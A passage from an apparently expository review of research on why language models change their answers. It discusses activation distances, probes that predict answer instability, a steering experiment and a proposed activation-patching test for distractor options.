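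In an earlier study, *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) collected hundreds of cases in which one harmless change to an image or question altered the model's answer and another did not. At every layer, activations moved further on average when the answer changed than when it did not. For changes to the image, however, this difference shrank in the last layers, where they had expected it to be large.

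Distance is an imperfect guide because direction also matters. If the final vector h changes by Δh, the log-odds of A over B at temperature 1 change by

ΔL = (w_A − w_B) · Δh

where w_A and w_B are the fixed vectors for the two letters. A long move at right angles to w_A − w_B leaves the odds exactly as they were, while a short move along it can switch the answer. The same letter can therefore follow from quite different activations, so a stable answer does not prove that the processing behind it was stable.

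### Predicting which answers will change

If activations contain signs of instability, a probe might detect them before the answer changes. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 4B mathematics questions and then repeatedly replied "Think again" or "You are wrong". Their probes used the activations at each turn to predict whether the next answer would differ. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

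With "Think again", the probes' score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.89 by layer 3 and then stayed level. With "You are wrong", it peaked at 0.58 and mostly stayed between 0.51 and 0.55. The paper describes these scores both as accuracy and as predicted probabilities. The early rise with "Think again" may mean that the probes picked up something simple, such as how often the model had already changed its answer in the conversation. He and colleagues tested one model on one dataset and did not calculate margins of error.

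Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (November 2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, tried to predict whether a reasoning model that solved a competition problem would still solve it after the problem was changed. They counted a correct answer as robust if no type of change lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as fragile if any type lowered it by at least 25. Without using these labels, they trained probes on 497 other problems to predict how long a model would reason, then classed problems with short predicted reasoning as robust.

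This method was right in 28 of 34 cases from four small models, compared with 24 for a rule based on problem length and 18 for a fixed prediction for each model. However, the researchers had chosen the rule that easier problems are more robust after looking at the same 34 cases. On a hidden set of 14 cases, the probes got 10 right and fixed predictions got 9. On 137 cases from MATH, another collection of problems, easier problems tended to be less robust.

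The labels also may not reliably show how distractors affect answers. Most of the fragile answers to competition problems seem to have failed because an added premise contradicted the problem, and the correct response was to say that no solution existed. These cases test whether a model checks its premises, not whether it can ignore irrelevant information.

Ishraq and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information their probes detect. They steered Qwen3.5-4B by pushing its activations along the probe's direction at layer 15. This raised or lowered the reasoning length predicted from later layers by about 20%, but the actual length hardly changed. If the actual length had followed the prediction exactly, its natural logarithm would have differed by 0.26 to 0.37 between the upward and downward pushes. The measured difference was 0.001, with a margin of error of about 0.1.

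The result makes it unlikely that the push had a strong effect, but it covers only one layer, one direction, one strength and one model. Difficulty seemed to be spread over 20 to 50 directions, so a broader intervention might still have worked. We therefore can't tell from a probe's accurate predictions which activations to change to make an answer more stable.

### The test for one added distractor

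The decisive experiment would be to run the same question with and without one distractor, find where the two runs diverge, and patch activations between them. No published study seems to have done this. Tulchinskii and colleagues added two options to every question but did not patch activations between the longer and shorter lists.

The distractor, C, should come last. In these models each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the activations for the question and for options A and B will be the same in both runs, apart from rounding. If the model answers immediately and switches from A to B, the cause must be how C and the positions after it use the information about A and B. Sun and colleagues could not isolate the cause in this way because their persuasive passage came before the options and could change how the model represented them.

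The researchers would need questions on which adding C reliably switches the answer from A to B, and similar ones on which it does not. They would run the model with and without C, compare the two runs at the words after the list of options, which both prompts contain, and replace one attention head's output at a time with its output from the other run. Suppose the log-odds of A over B are 0.5 nats without C and −0.2 with it. If patching one head from the run without C into the run with C raises the log-odds to 0.3, it recovers 0.5 of the 0.7-nat difference, or 71%. Patching the same head in the opposite direction should push the answer towards B.

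Replacing the whole vector at the last position in a late layer would restore A too, but only because that vector already contains the answer. Blocking particular heads from attending to C would be more informative. If A returns when the heads that select an option are blocked, the distractor changed the comparison between options. If A returns only when the heads that attach a letter are blocked, the model had still selected A but failed to attach the right letter. Patching the same heads with activations from a run with a harmless distractor would help rule out side effects of the intervention.

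If the model reasons in writing, the researchers would also have to keep its written reasoning the same in both runs, because otherwise the text would soon differ. They would also need the model's weights, so outsiders could not run the test on Jev or other closed commercial models, including the strongest ones.
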